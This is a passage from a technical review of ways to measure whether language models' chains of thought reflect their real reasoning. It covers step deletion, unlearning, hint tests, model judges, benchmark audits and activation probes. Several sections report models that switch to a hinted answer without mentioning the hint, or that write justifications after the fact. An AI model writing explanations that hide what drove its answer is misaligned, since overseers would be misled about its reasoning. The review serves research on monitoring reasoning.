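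Basu and Chakraborty call the low-scoring chains decorative and attribute the high scores to reinforcement learning on reasoning. But GSM8K is easy enough that a model like GPT-5.4 could redo a deleted step or solve the problem from a single sentence, whether or not its original chain was faithful.

The o4-mini figures also look doubtful because of a sentiment test with two possible answers, positive and negative. One sentence of the chain restored o4-mini's original answer only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing would match it about half the time. The most likely explanation is that the grading program could not read an answer in many of o4-mini's replies. If the program also counted such replies as changed answers in the deletion test, it inflated o4-mini's necessity score.

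Results for Kimi K2.5 show a different limit of testing faithfulness by deleting single steps. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 2% when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it wrote a chain of thought first, but deleting one sentence from the chain changed only 1.4% of its answers. If those figures are right, a model can need its chain to answer correctly without needing any particular sentence in it.

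#### Making the model forget a step

A model can redo a deleted step because it still has the relevant knowledge in its weights. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) therefore describes a method that changes the weights to make the model forget one step, then asks the question again without any chain. In the strict version, a chain counts as faithful if forgetting at least one of its steps changes the answer. The graded version gives each step a value between 0 and 1 for how much probability moved away from the original answer.

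This method tests the computation inside the model more directly than deleting text does, but it requires access to the weights and works only on questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. A changed answer is informative only if the training hasn't damaged the model more generally.

### Normalised Logit Difference Decay

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure confidence with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. They start from a chain that led to a correct answer and record the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token. Then they put an error into step k, delete everything after it, and record the margin again. Dividing each margin by S, the typical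 spread of that model's logits, gives LD, the standardised logit difference. The score, called NLDD, is the percentage of the margin that disappears:

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupted) / |LD_clean|

Ye and colleagues divide the margin by S to make different models comparable, but this has no effect on the final score, NLDD, because S cancels. If the margin falls from 6 to 3 and S is 2, LD falls from 3 to 1.5 and NLDD is 50. If S is 1, LD falls from 6 to 3 and NLDD is still 50. Dividing by the clean margin already puts the models on a common scale.

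A score of 0 means the error made no difference, and a score above 100 means the model now ranks a different token higher. A negative score means the error increased the model's confidence in the correct answer.

The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 100 problems per task. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder both had average faithfulness scores above 96. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, Gemma 2 9B averaged −52.5 while getting 99% of the answers right. This negative score means that the chain affects the answer, apparently by making the model less sure of it. Ye and colleagues instead take the score as a sign that Gemma's answers don't depend on its chains, but independence would give a score near 0.

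They also report a "reasoning horizon", the step at which the average score peaks, and place it 70–85% of the way through the chain. They conclude that later steps contribute little or even do harm. On GSM8K the peak came at step 5 of 6, so only one later step supports that conclusion there. The test also mixes the effect of the error itself with the effect of losing later steps, because an error at step 2 removes four later steps and an error at step 5 removes only one.

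Ye and colleagues exclude a chain only if its clean margin is almost exactly zero, so a chain whose margin falls from 0.01 to −0.99 gets a score of 10,000, which can outweigh a hundred ordinary scores in the average. For GSM8K, they compare only the first token of the answer, so in a model that splits numbers into digits, an error that turns 18 into 19 leaves the compared token unchanged.

### Planting a hint in the question

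A hint test introduces a known influence on the answer and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first as written and then with hints that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Young then counted how often the chain acknowledged the hint when a model switched to the hinted answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young's work followed 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, who reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

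The result depends on which text the researcher checks. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final replies.

The hint may not have caused a switch, since models often change their answers when they sample a new chain. *Two Regimes* used hints that pointed to the correct answer and kept the cases where a wrong answer became right. When the models tried those problems once more without the hint, they solved 59% of them. Young's hints should produce fewer accidental switches because they point to a particular wrong option, which a model is less likely to choose by chance.

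#### Three classifiers, three rates

Computing a faithfulness score requires judging whether each chain acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three classifiers on the same 10,276 chains. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and rated 74.4% of the chains faithful. The second also searched for patterns, but sent any chain without a match to a panel of three language models, and rated 82.6% faithful. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer and rated 69.7% faithful.

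The pipeline can only add to what the patterns find, so its rate had to be at least as high. The pipeline and Sonnet gave different rates because they count different things. For example, a chain may mention that the user favours B but present its chemistry working as the reason for concluding B. When the hint was somebody's opinion, the pipeline rated 97.3% of chains faithful and Sonnet 53.9%. Only the pipeline rated the chain faithful in 883 of those cases, and only Sonnet did in 2. When the hint was grading code, the rates were much closer, at 80.6% for the pipeline and 77.7% for Sonnet.

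The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8%, both far above the 39% from Chen and colleagues, who used a different prompt and model version. A faithfulness rate from a hint test therefore means little without the exact wording of the classifier. (The breakdown of the pattern results by type of hint averages about 82% instead of 74.4%, so one of those two sets of figures must be wrong.)

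#### What an unmentioned hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain can leave something out without misreporting the rest. A short text can't list everything that influenced a computation, so a missing hint may show only that the explanation is incomplete. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains counted as unfaithful. When they replaced those chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. They also applied the unlearning method to the same chains, and for Llama 3.2 3B it rated as faithful at least half of those it could handle.

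Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. If 2 of 10 chains that followed the hint mention it, that chance is 20% when drawing one chain and 67% when drawing four. With a hint from a supposed Stanford professor, the chance for Gemma 3 4B approached 90% at k = 16. With hints in metadata or marked with black squares, it barely rose as k increased in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if mentions were a matter of luck, the chance would grow similarly for all the hints.

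That argument is weak, because growth depends heavily on the starting rate. If each chain has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentions it is 81%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 1.6%, which looks flat on a graph. Also, a reader usually sees one chain, and a mention of the hint in another sample wouldn't make that chain more complete.

The study's strongest evidence comes from swapping chains. It attaches the chain a model wrote after seeing the hint to the question without the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and chain. If the swapped chain raises it to 0.50, the indirect effect is 0.40, which is the part of the hint's influence that passes through the chain. Adding the hint while keeping the original chain gives the direct effect. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above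 zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains never mentioned the professor.

So those chains helped to produce the answer, but that doesn't make them faithful. A persuasive but false argument for B would also raise the probability of B, and so would a chain that ends by naming B. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't prove the written steps false. But the professor's opinion may be the most important fact for a reader who wants to know why the model chose B, and the chain doesn't mention it.

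### Asking a model to judge the chain

A model judge grades a chain according to instructions. In *Two Regimes*, GPT-4o-mini received the question, the answer options and the full chain, but not the correct answer, and scored the chain from 0 to 100 for how unfaithful it seemed. This method needs no access to the weights or probabilities of the model that generated the chain, and it can be applied to any kind of question.

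The judge's only input is text. It can detect signs of an invalid chain, such as a gap, a contradiction or a conclusion that doesn't follow. But it can't distinguish between the two identical chains for Sara's apples, only one of which was faithful. A judge can do better than chance only if unfaithful chains tend to read differently from faithful ones. Measuring how often they do requires comparison with human labels, which the next section covers.

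Judges in hint tests have an easier task because the hint is known in advance, but they still make many mistakes. The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used agreed with their annotations 80% of the time. Yet only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned it. Overall agreement can still be high because most chains don't mention the hint, so a judge that nearly always answers "no" is usually right. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their dot-replacement and unlearning tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, and their findings held.

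### When recovering from an error lowers the score

The adding-mistakes test inserts an error into the chain of thought and treats every unchanged final answer as evidence of unfaithfulness. A model that recovers from the error therefore looks unfaithful, even if it explicitly corrects the error, because the score depends only on the final answer.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) separate the cases that the score combines. They changed one step in a correct chain, deleted the steps after it and let the model continue. The model could then bypass the error silently, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B did each.

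| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Silent bypass | Open correction | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable, because it depends mainly on whether the answer was wrong. A model judge separated silent bypasses from open corrections. When Jia and Mu judged recoveries again with four versions of the judge's prompt, the share labelled silent bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed with each other almost completely. Most of their disagreements with the judge were over continuations that the judge labelled open corrections and both people labelled silent bypasses.

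Jia and Mu attribute the pattern to difficulty, since a model can ignore a bad step when the problem is easy for it. They credit difficulty with 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains, and the type of error with 0.8%. But the type of error clearly mattered on at least one task. Gemma followed the error in 64.5% of cases when they altered numbers in multistep arithmetic problems, compared with no more than about 24% when they inserted misleading sentences into the same kind of problem.

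Whether a silent bypass shows unfaithfulness is disputed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that it does, because following the written steps literally would lead to a different answer, so the model must have relied on computation it didn't write down. That is true of the edited chain, but the experimenter wrote the faulty step. The model may originally have written 12 + 8 = 20 and used that result. After the experimenter changes the 20 to 25, the model can go back to the question and add again. The test then shows that the model can manage without the step, but not that it did so the first time. The argument is much stronger when the model made the error itself.

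### Scores that follow accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated Lanham and colleagues' model-size experiment with three families of open models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They again measured the share of questions where a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and counted a higher share as less faithful. As in the original experiment, Llama 2 chains seemed to become less faithful as the models grew.

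The measure has an obvious flaw with weak models, which often favour one letter. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without a chain every time, although this says nothing about its reasoning. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues asked each question again without a chain, with the options in a different order, and counted how often the model chose the same letter as before. Then they divided:

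normalised score = share of same answers with and without a chain / share of same letters after shuffling

For the model that always picks A, the normalised score is 100% / 100% = 1. A strong model might give the same answer with and without a chain of thought on 90% of four-option questions. When the options are reordered, it follows the right answer to its new letter, so it repeats its old letter only about a quarter of the time. Its normalised score would be 90% / 25% = 3.6. The two models' normalised scores are much further apart than their raw scores of 1.0 and 0.9. Bentham and colleagues say the correction lowers the unfaithfulness of weak models. Under their formula, it can do so only relative to strong models, because dividing by a share of 100% or less never reduces a score.

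After the scores were normalised to correct for models' preferences for particular answer letters, they mostly followed accuracy, which explained 74% of their variation, compared with 2.5% for the raw scores. Much of this correlation is unavoidable. On ARC Easy, the model that Lanham and colleagues tested was right 96% of the time both with and without a chain, so its two sets of answers had to agree on at least about 92% of the questions, however faithful its chains were. Taken at face value, the measure implies that a model's explanations become less faithful as it gets better at a task. Bentham and colleagues reject that conclusion and advise against using changes in the answer to measure faithfulness.

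The same problem affects any score that rises when a model fails after its chain is damaged, including scores based on step removal. It's less serious for scores based on contradictions. In the reversed-question test by Arcuschin and colleagues, each model answers each question ten times. A pair counts as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points, the model leans towards yes or no on that type of question, and this lean explains the worse result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking was unfaithful on 1.84% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 0.45%, although the two models were about equally accurate.

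## How well faithfulness scores identify unfaithful chains

To measure how well a score identifies unfaithful chains, researchers need chains they already know are faithful or unfaithful. Validity is fairly easy to label because a person or a program can check the steps against the question. Faithfulness is harder to label because it depends on what happened inside the model, which nobody can observe well enough to produce correct labels. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, doubt that human judges can provide these labels, since people can't follow a computation spread over billions of parameters.

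Researchers have tried to get around this by editing a model so that they know in advance why it gives an answer, or by having experts read chains and label visible signs of unfaithfulness.

### Edited models with known reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited models in pairs. For example, they gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful only to the first copy's reasoning.

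Each faithfulness score was computed for both explanations using one of the copies. The score's causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation got the higher value, with a tie counting as half. As with AUROC, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but here the two explanations being compared always belong to the same question.

| Task | Question | Reason in one copy | Reason in the other copy |
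|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | No, she is a researcher | No, she is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what? | France, because Paris is its capital | France, because Paris is a city there |
| Object counting | How many of countertop, grape and kiwifruit are fruits? | Two: grape and kiwifruit | Two: countertop and kiwifruit |
| Multi-hop reasoning | A question that needs several facts | One fact altered | The same fact altered differently |

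In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, and supplied the explanations instead of letting the models write them. The next table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, then Gemma 2 9B. Most of the scores adapt the tests by Lanham and colleagues to measure the change in the answer's probability. CC-SHAP compares how much each word of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation.

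| Score | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler text | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |

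The filler-text score, which replaces the explanation with dots, was the only one clearly above chance on every task with both models. It needed probabilities to achieve this; when Zaman and Srivastava counted only whether the answer changed, its result for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.83 to 0.50.

Filler text might do best on this test for a simpler reason. The score is the answer's probability with the explanation minus its probability with the dots. Both explanations in a pair go with the same question and the same copy of the model, so the probability with the dots is almost the same for both and nearly cancels when their scores are compared. The comparison then mostly shows which explanation makes the model surer of its answer. An explanation that agrees with the facts in the prompt will usually make the model surer, whether or not the model needed it. Zaman and Srivastava also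 tried replacing every explanation with the same short row of symbols, which makes the term cancel exactly. The results improved on three tasks and held steady on object counting.

The filler-text score's lead also depends on the supplied explanations. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, the filler-text score's average over the four tasks fell from 0.68 to 0.50, and paraphrasing scored highest. However, Qwen's explanations for the analogy and counting tasks often failed to reflect the edited facts, so some labels in that comparison may be wrong.

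Even with supplied explanations, the labels are accurate only if the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the faithful explanation was more probable under the edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but less than half the time on the analogy task, probably because the edits didn't fully override the real capitals the models had learned. The analogy results therefore deserve little weight, including CC-SHAP's 0.94. Testing larger models didn't settle how the metrics rank. With instruction-tuned Qwen models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the filler-text metric scored 0.66, 0.94 and 0.90 on object counting, and 0.93, 0.36 and 0.22 on analogies.

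### What the experts labelled in FaithCoT-Bench

Shen and colleagues used human labels for FaithCoT-Bench. They took 100 questions each from LogiQA, AQuA (algebra word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), plus 78 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reasoning chains.

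The two annotators first labelled every chain separately, noting their confidence. They then discussed the doubtful and disputed cases, developed a more detailed list of warning signs, and checked each other's labels against it. They discarded any chain on which they still disagreed. The high agreement reported for the benchmark was measured on the final labels, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree when labelling independently.

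The labels partly measure whether the reasoning is valid, although annotators were supposed to ignore whether the answer was right and could label a chain faithful even if it contained mistakes. Of the unfaithful cases, 57.7% are "spurious reasoning chains", with flaws such as gaps and contradictions, and 41.7% are post-hoc reasoning. The most common single sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, at 24.4%.

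Some labels are hard to defend on either ground. One model, asked what "coma" originally stood for, traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it had never stood for anything. The annotators marked the chain unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, though the printed steps contain no obvious reversal. The stated reason for another label is that the chain "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", which is a guess about the model's process.

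### Eleven detectors on AQuA

Shen and colleagues tested eleven detectors against these labels. The two baselines are random guessing and perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the model. Five detectors alter the chain or the answer options and check whether the answer changes. Answer tracing follows the answer's probability as the chain grows, and information gain measures how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about the chain. The last two use a model as a judge, one to check each step and the other to rate the faithfulness of the whole chain.

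The table gives F1 scores on AQuA, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful chains that the detector flags). Perplexity, answer tracing and information gain need token probabilities, and the benchmark has no results for them on the two closed models.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
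|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.4 | 40.7 | 10.1 | 13.6 |
| Perplexity | 36.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Adding mistakes | 66.7 | 59.2 | 42.6 | 40.0 |
| Shuffling the options | 16.7 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 14.3 |
| Removing steps | 46.2 | 22.7 | 44.4 | 15.4 |
| Early answering | 53.3 | 28.6 | 10.7 | 30.3 |
| Paraphrasing | 42.9 | 21.3 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| Answer tracing | 30.8 | 36.4 | – | – |
| Information gain | 20.2 | 39.3 | – | – |
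| Judge, step by step | 70.3 | 72.3 | 46.3 | 37.5 |
| Judge, whole chain | 67.8 | 73.3 | 54.5 | 41.6 |

One of the two judges had the highest score for every model. Adding mistakes scored closest to the judges on the two open models, and it beat the step-by-step judge on Gemini's chains. On Qwen's chains, every other detector that alters the chain or the options did worse than random guessing. Shen and colleagues suggest that adding mistakes works well on AQuA because each step of an algebra solution tends to depend on the one before. On factual questions, the answer more often doesn't depend on the altered step.

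Shen and colleagues also conclude that stronger models write more deceptive chains, because detectors have lower F1 scores on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. But F1 depends heavily on how common unfaithful chains are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of unfaithful chains and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. Its F1 is 76 if a quarter of the chains are unfaithful, but 48 if only 6% are. The F1 of random guessing also fell, from about 40 on the open models to 10 on GPT-4o-mini, which implies that only about 6% of GPT-4o-mini's AQuA chains were unfaithful. The AQuA scores therefore can't show that unfaithful chains from GPT-4o-mini are harder to detect.

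The figures for GPT-4o-mini also imply conflicting shares of unfaithful chains. Removing steps has an accuracy of 93.2% and an F1 of 44.4, which is possible only if fewer than a tenth of the chains are unfaithful. The whole-chain judge has an accuracy of 63.0% and an F1 of 54.5, which is possible only if more than a fifth are. Perhaps the judge's "uncertain" verdicts count as errors in one measure but not the other.

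The judges also had an advantage because the benchmark's judging prompt describes the same two kinds of unfaithfulness as the annotators' guidelines, so both looked for the same signs in the same text. On AQuA, the judge that looks only for faulty steps did about as well on the open models as the whole-chain judge, which looks for unfaithfulness. On LogiQA, the whole-chain judge did much better, scoring 77.7 against 59.4 on Llama's chains, so the labels don't only record faulty steps.

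### A wrong answer as a warning sign

*Two Regimes* audited FaithCoT-Bench by testing whether any purpose-built score did better than a simple baseline that flags a chain as unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong. The baseline needs the answer key, so it can't be used as a detector in practice, but it shows how much a score could achieve by tracking accuracy alone.

The table gives each score's AUROC against the expert labels, measured on the 633 Llama and Qwen chains that had every automatic score available. The exception is the judge, GPT-4o-mini with one fixed prompt, whose figure covers all 1,303 labelled chains from the four models. Its AUROC on the 633 chains was 0.771.

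| Signal of unfaithfulness | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model judge | 0.782 |
| Wrong answer | 0.696 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 |
| Number of steps that don't follow from earlier text | 0.569 |
| Structure of the dependency graph (better of two measures) | 0.543 |
| Step-removal score, used as intended | 0.349 |

Only the judge identified unfaithful chains better than checking whether the answer was wrong. The step-removal score did worse than guessing because it tended to rate unfaithful chains as more faithful than faithful ones. If its ratings were reversed, it would reach 0.651, which is no better than checking the answer.

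The result for wrong answers is easy to recalculate from the label counts. The chains in the public version of the benchmark that the audit used divide as follows.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 |

Of the 340 unfaithful chains, 68.5% ended in a wrong answer, compared with 29.2% of the 963 faithful ones. Using a wrong answer as a yes-or-no signal of unfaithfulness therefore gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.685 − 0.292)/2, or about 0.70.

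In the benchmark's own paper, 204 of 389 unfaithful chains (52% instead of 69%) end in a wrong answer, and the same calculation gives an AUROC of only 0.64. The older labels are no longer public, so nobody can recompute the other scores for comparison. Wrong answers and unfaithfulness are linked in both versions, but the strength of the link is uncertain.

The documentation also listed the four label codes in the wrong order, with correct and wrong answers swapped. The audit found this by comparing the codes with the stored answers, and the maintainers have since corrected the documentation.

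### Correct and wrong answers separately

If a score only tracks accuracy, it can't identify unfaithful chains within a group whose answers are all wrong or all correct. *Two Regimes* therefore repeated the test within each group.

| Signal | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step-removal score, used as intended | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Step-removal score, reversed | 0.530 | 0.667 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.481 | 0.659 |
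| Steps that don't follow | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Number of steps | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| Model judge | 0.679 | 0.830 |

Prefix instability measures how much the answer probabilities shift from one step of the chain to the next. Like the step-removal score, it identifies unfaithful chains only when read in the opposite direction from the one intended. The number of steps that don't follow logically mostly reflects the chain's length, since the proportion of such steps identified unfaithful chains no better than guessing in either group.

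Among wrong answers, no algorithmic score was clearly better than chance at separating honest mistakes from unfaithful chains. The sample of 270 chains is too small to rule out a small effect, and the 95% interval for the reversed step-removal score runs from 0.46 to 0.60. Wrong answers are also the cases in which a user most needs to know whether the chain shows what went wrong.

When the answer was wrong, the judge could still identify unfaithful chains to some extent, although its AUROC of 0.679 slightly overstates how well. Pooling the four models raised that figure, and within each model the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.66. It also varied by dataset. On AQuA it was 0.880 for wrong answers and 0.905 for correct ones, while on TruthfulQA it was 0.604 and 0.724. The annotators may have known which answers were correct when they labelled the chains, but that can't explain differences among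 chains whose answers are all wrong.

#### What judges overlook

Readers made the labels, so a judge scores well by noticing what careful readers notice. A test with planted errors gives an idea of what judges miss. In *C2-Faith* (2026), Mittal and Arike started from 450 solutions to MATH problems in which human raters had approved every step, then replaced one step or deleted several. They use "faithful" to mean that the steps follow logically and none is missing, which is closer to validity. Three judge models that saw whole solutions reported an error in 88% to 94% of those with a planted error, but also in 40% to 55% of the untouched ones.

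Missing steps had the opposite effect. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps in the middle of a solution, the judges still gave it about 3 out of 4 for completeness. Some of the deleted steps may have been easy to reconstruct, but the result still casts doubt on judges of faithfulness, because skipped steps are the most common sign of unfaithfulness in FaithCoT-Bench.

#### Looking inside the model

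A detector that reads the model's activations could, in principle, find what the text doesn't show. *Two Regimes* trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations. For Llama's wrong answers, where the algorithmic scores failed, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.67 on chains it hadn't been trained on. Its scores were almost unrelated to the judge's, and averaging the two raised the AUROC on those chains from 0.60 for the judge alone to 0.70. These results cover only 144 chains from one model, and the same probe found no clear signal in Qwen's wrong answers.

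*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind FaithCoT-Bench, introduces a more elaborate detector called CIE-Scorer. It traces how selected words in each sentence of the chain depend on features inside the model. It then builds one graph from these traces and another from the model's representation of the written sentences, and treats a large distance between the two as a sign of unfaithfulness. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on all four of the benchmark's datasets. These results are promising, but the benchmark's labels came from people who saw only the text, so matching them doesn't prove that the graphs differ where the written reasoning departs from the model's actual computation.

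Training detectors on manufactured chains doesn't solve this problem either, since they can evidently do well on such chains without learning to recognise what the experts call unfaithful. *Two Regimes* trained probes to separate genuine solutions from chains that a model wrote to justify an answer it had been given. The probes did well on new chains of the same kind, with an AUROC of 0.74 for Llama and 0.81 for Qwen. They found no clear signal on the chains that the experts had labelled, and their average AUROC for Llama's wrong answers was 0.43. Probes trained on hinted chains did somewhat better on those, averaging 0.62.

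### Why the step-removal score is inverted

The average step-removal scores for the four groups suggest why the measure fails.

| Group | Average step-removal score |
|---|---|
| Faithful, correct answer | 0.230 |
| Faithful, wrong answer | 0.371 |
| Unfaithful, wrong answer | 0.397 |
| Unfaithful, correct answer | 0.405 |

Faithful chains with correct answers have the lowest average score, although a high score is supposed to mean that the answer depends on the steps. *Two Regimes* proposes that the score measures how much the answer depends on the written text. If a step is deleted, a model that can solve the problem redoes it, so its faithful chain scores low. An unfaithful chain scores high because the model could only justify an answer and can't replace the missing step.

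The results for correct and wrong answers fit this account. Among correct answers, the intended score is clearly inverted, with an AUROC of 0.333. Among wrong answers, where the model couldn't solve the problem whether or not its chain was honest, the score is close to chance. Part of the overall inversion comes from combining the two groups, because most faithful chains have correct answers and correct answers get lower scores.

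The audit found the same inversion in hinted chains, in which a model changed a wrong answer to the hinted one without mentioning the hint. The AUROC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. As the audit acknowledges, this support is weaker than it seems, because the genuine chains came from problems the model had solved without help and so were bound to survive deletions well. The result confirms that the score reacts to what a model can do alone, but not that the explanation holds for every kind of unfaithful chain.

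Reversing the score isn't a safe fix, because it would flag chains that the answer depends on. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out its working, its answer should depend on the chain when the chain is faithful.

The explanation also helps reconcile the audit with the results from the edited models, where early answering and filler text mostly ranked faithful explanations higher. In those results, each pair of explanations concerned one question and one model, so difficulty did not vary within a pair. FaithCoT-Bench uses the scores to rank chains from different questions, and differences in difficulty can outweigh differences in faithfulness. A person deciding which of a thousand chains to distrust also has to compare chains from different questions.

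### Whether improving one score improves the others

If the scores all measured faithfulness, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun and colleagues tested this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on OpenBookQA and LogiQA. They had each model write several chains for each question and used one score to select the chains rated most and least faithful. Half of the runs trained the model to imitate the chains rated most faithful, while the rest trained it to prefer those chains to the ones rated least faithful.

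Four of the scores alter the chain: early answering, adding mistakes, paraphrasing and filler text. Training on one of these improved another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If the scores were unrelated, we would expect about 36 on each. Training on adding mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two scores conflict because paraphrasing rewards an answer that stays the same when the chain changes, while the other scores reward an answer that changes too.

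Improvements transferred more consistently from the unlearning method, which makes a model forget a step and checks whether its answer changes. Training on the unlearning score improved the text-based scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Training on a score computed by altering the chain improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases.

These counts include improvements of any size, and most were small, typically 0.01 to 0.04. The improvements could also share a cause other than faithfulness. Most of the text-based scores measure how much the answer's probability drops when the chain is changed, so anything that makes a model more confident given the full chain can raise several scores together. Training did raise accuracy on OpenBookQA, by 6 to 8 percentage points on average.

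In one of the printed examples, a model asked for a good strategy to improve health chose a spa trip but wrote that its benefits "might not directly equate to general health improvement". After training, it chose the same answer and cited the fact it had been given, that rest is good for health. The new chain is more valid because it supports the answer much better, but it isn't necessarily a more accurate account of how the model chose the spa trip. Sun and colleagues don't claim to have shown that any of the scores is correct.

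### How noise changes the mix of answers

Noise usually makes a model give more wrong answers, and wrong answers come with unfaithful chains more often than right answers do. Noise can therefore raise the overall rate of unfaithfulness even if the rate stays the same among right answers and among wrong answers.

In the audited labels, 107 of 789 correct answers (13.6%) and 233 of 514 wrong answers (45.3%) have an unfaithful chain. Suppose these rates stay fixed while typing errors in the questions raise a model's error rate from 10% to 30%.

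| Error rate | Unfaithful among correct answers | Unfaithful among wrong answers | Unfaithful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.6% | 45.3% | 0.9 × 13.6 + 0.1 × 45.3 = 16.8% |
| 30% | 13.6% | 45.3% | 0.7 × 13.6 + 0.3 × 45.3 = 23.1% |

A study that reported only the last column would conclude that typing errors make chains less faithful. With the counts from the benchmark's paper, the overall rate would rise from 26.3% to 32.0%, so the problem occurs with either version of the labels.

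In the audit's data, the automatic step-removal score averages about 0.27 for correct answers and 0.39 for wrong ones, so the same change in the error rate would raise its overall average from 0.28 to 0.30. The chains would appear slightly more faithful even though the labelled rate of unfaithfulness had risen.

Shen and colleagues report that 18.2% of the benchmark's chains on easy LogiQA questions were unfaithful, compared with 38.3% on hard ones. They attribute the rise to difficulty, but the same effect may explain some of it, because models also get more hard questions wrong.

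Noise tests must report faithfulness separately for correct and wrong answers. Even then, noise changes which questions are in each group. If misspellings make a model fail its hardest questions, the questions it still gets right are easier on average, and their chains may differ for that reason alone. A test could avoid this by comparing only the questions that the model gets right both with and without noise and, separately, those it gets wrong both times.

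The rates in this illustration can't be applied to the benchmarks that most noise studies use. FaithCoT-Bench has no questions from GSM8K, MATH or CommonsenseQA, and its questions contain no added noise. Its closest dataset to GSM8K and MATH is AQuA, which is multiple-choice. Part of the gap between 13.6% and 45.3% comes from the mix of subjects, since the biomedical questions supply 29% of the wrong answers but only 1.5% of the correct ones. Measuring how noise affects faithfulness on GSM8K would require labelled chains for the same GSM8K questions with and without noise.

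## Checking the steps for errors directly

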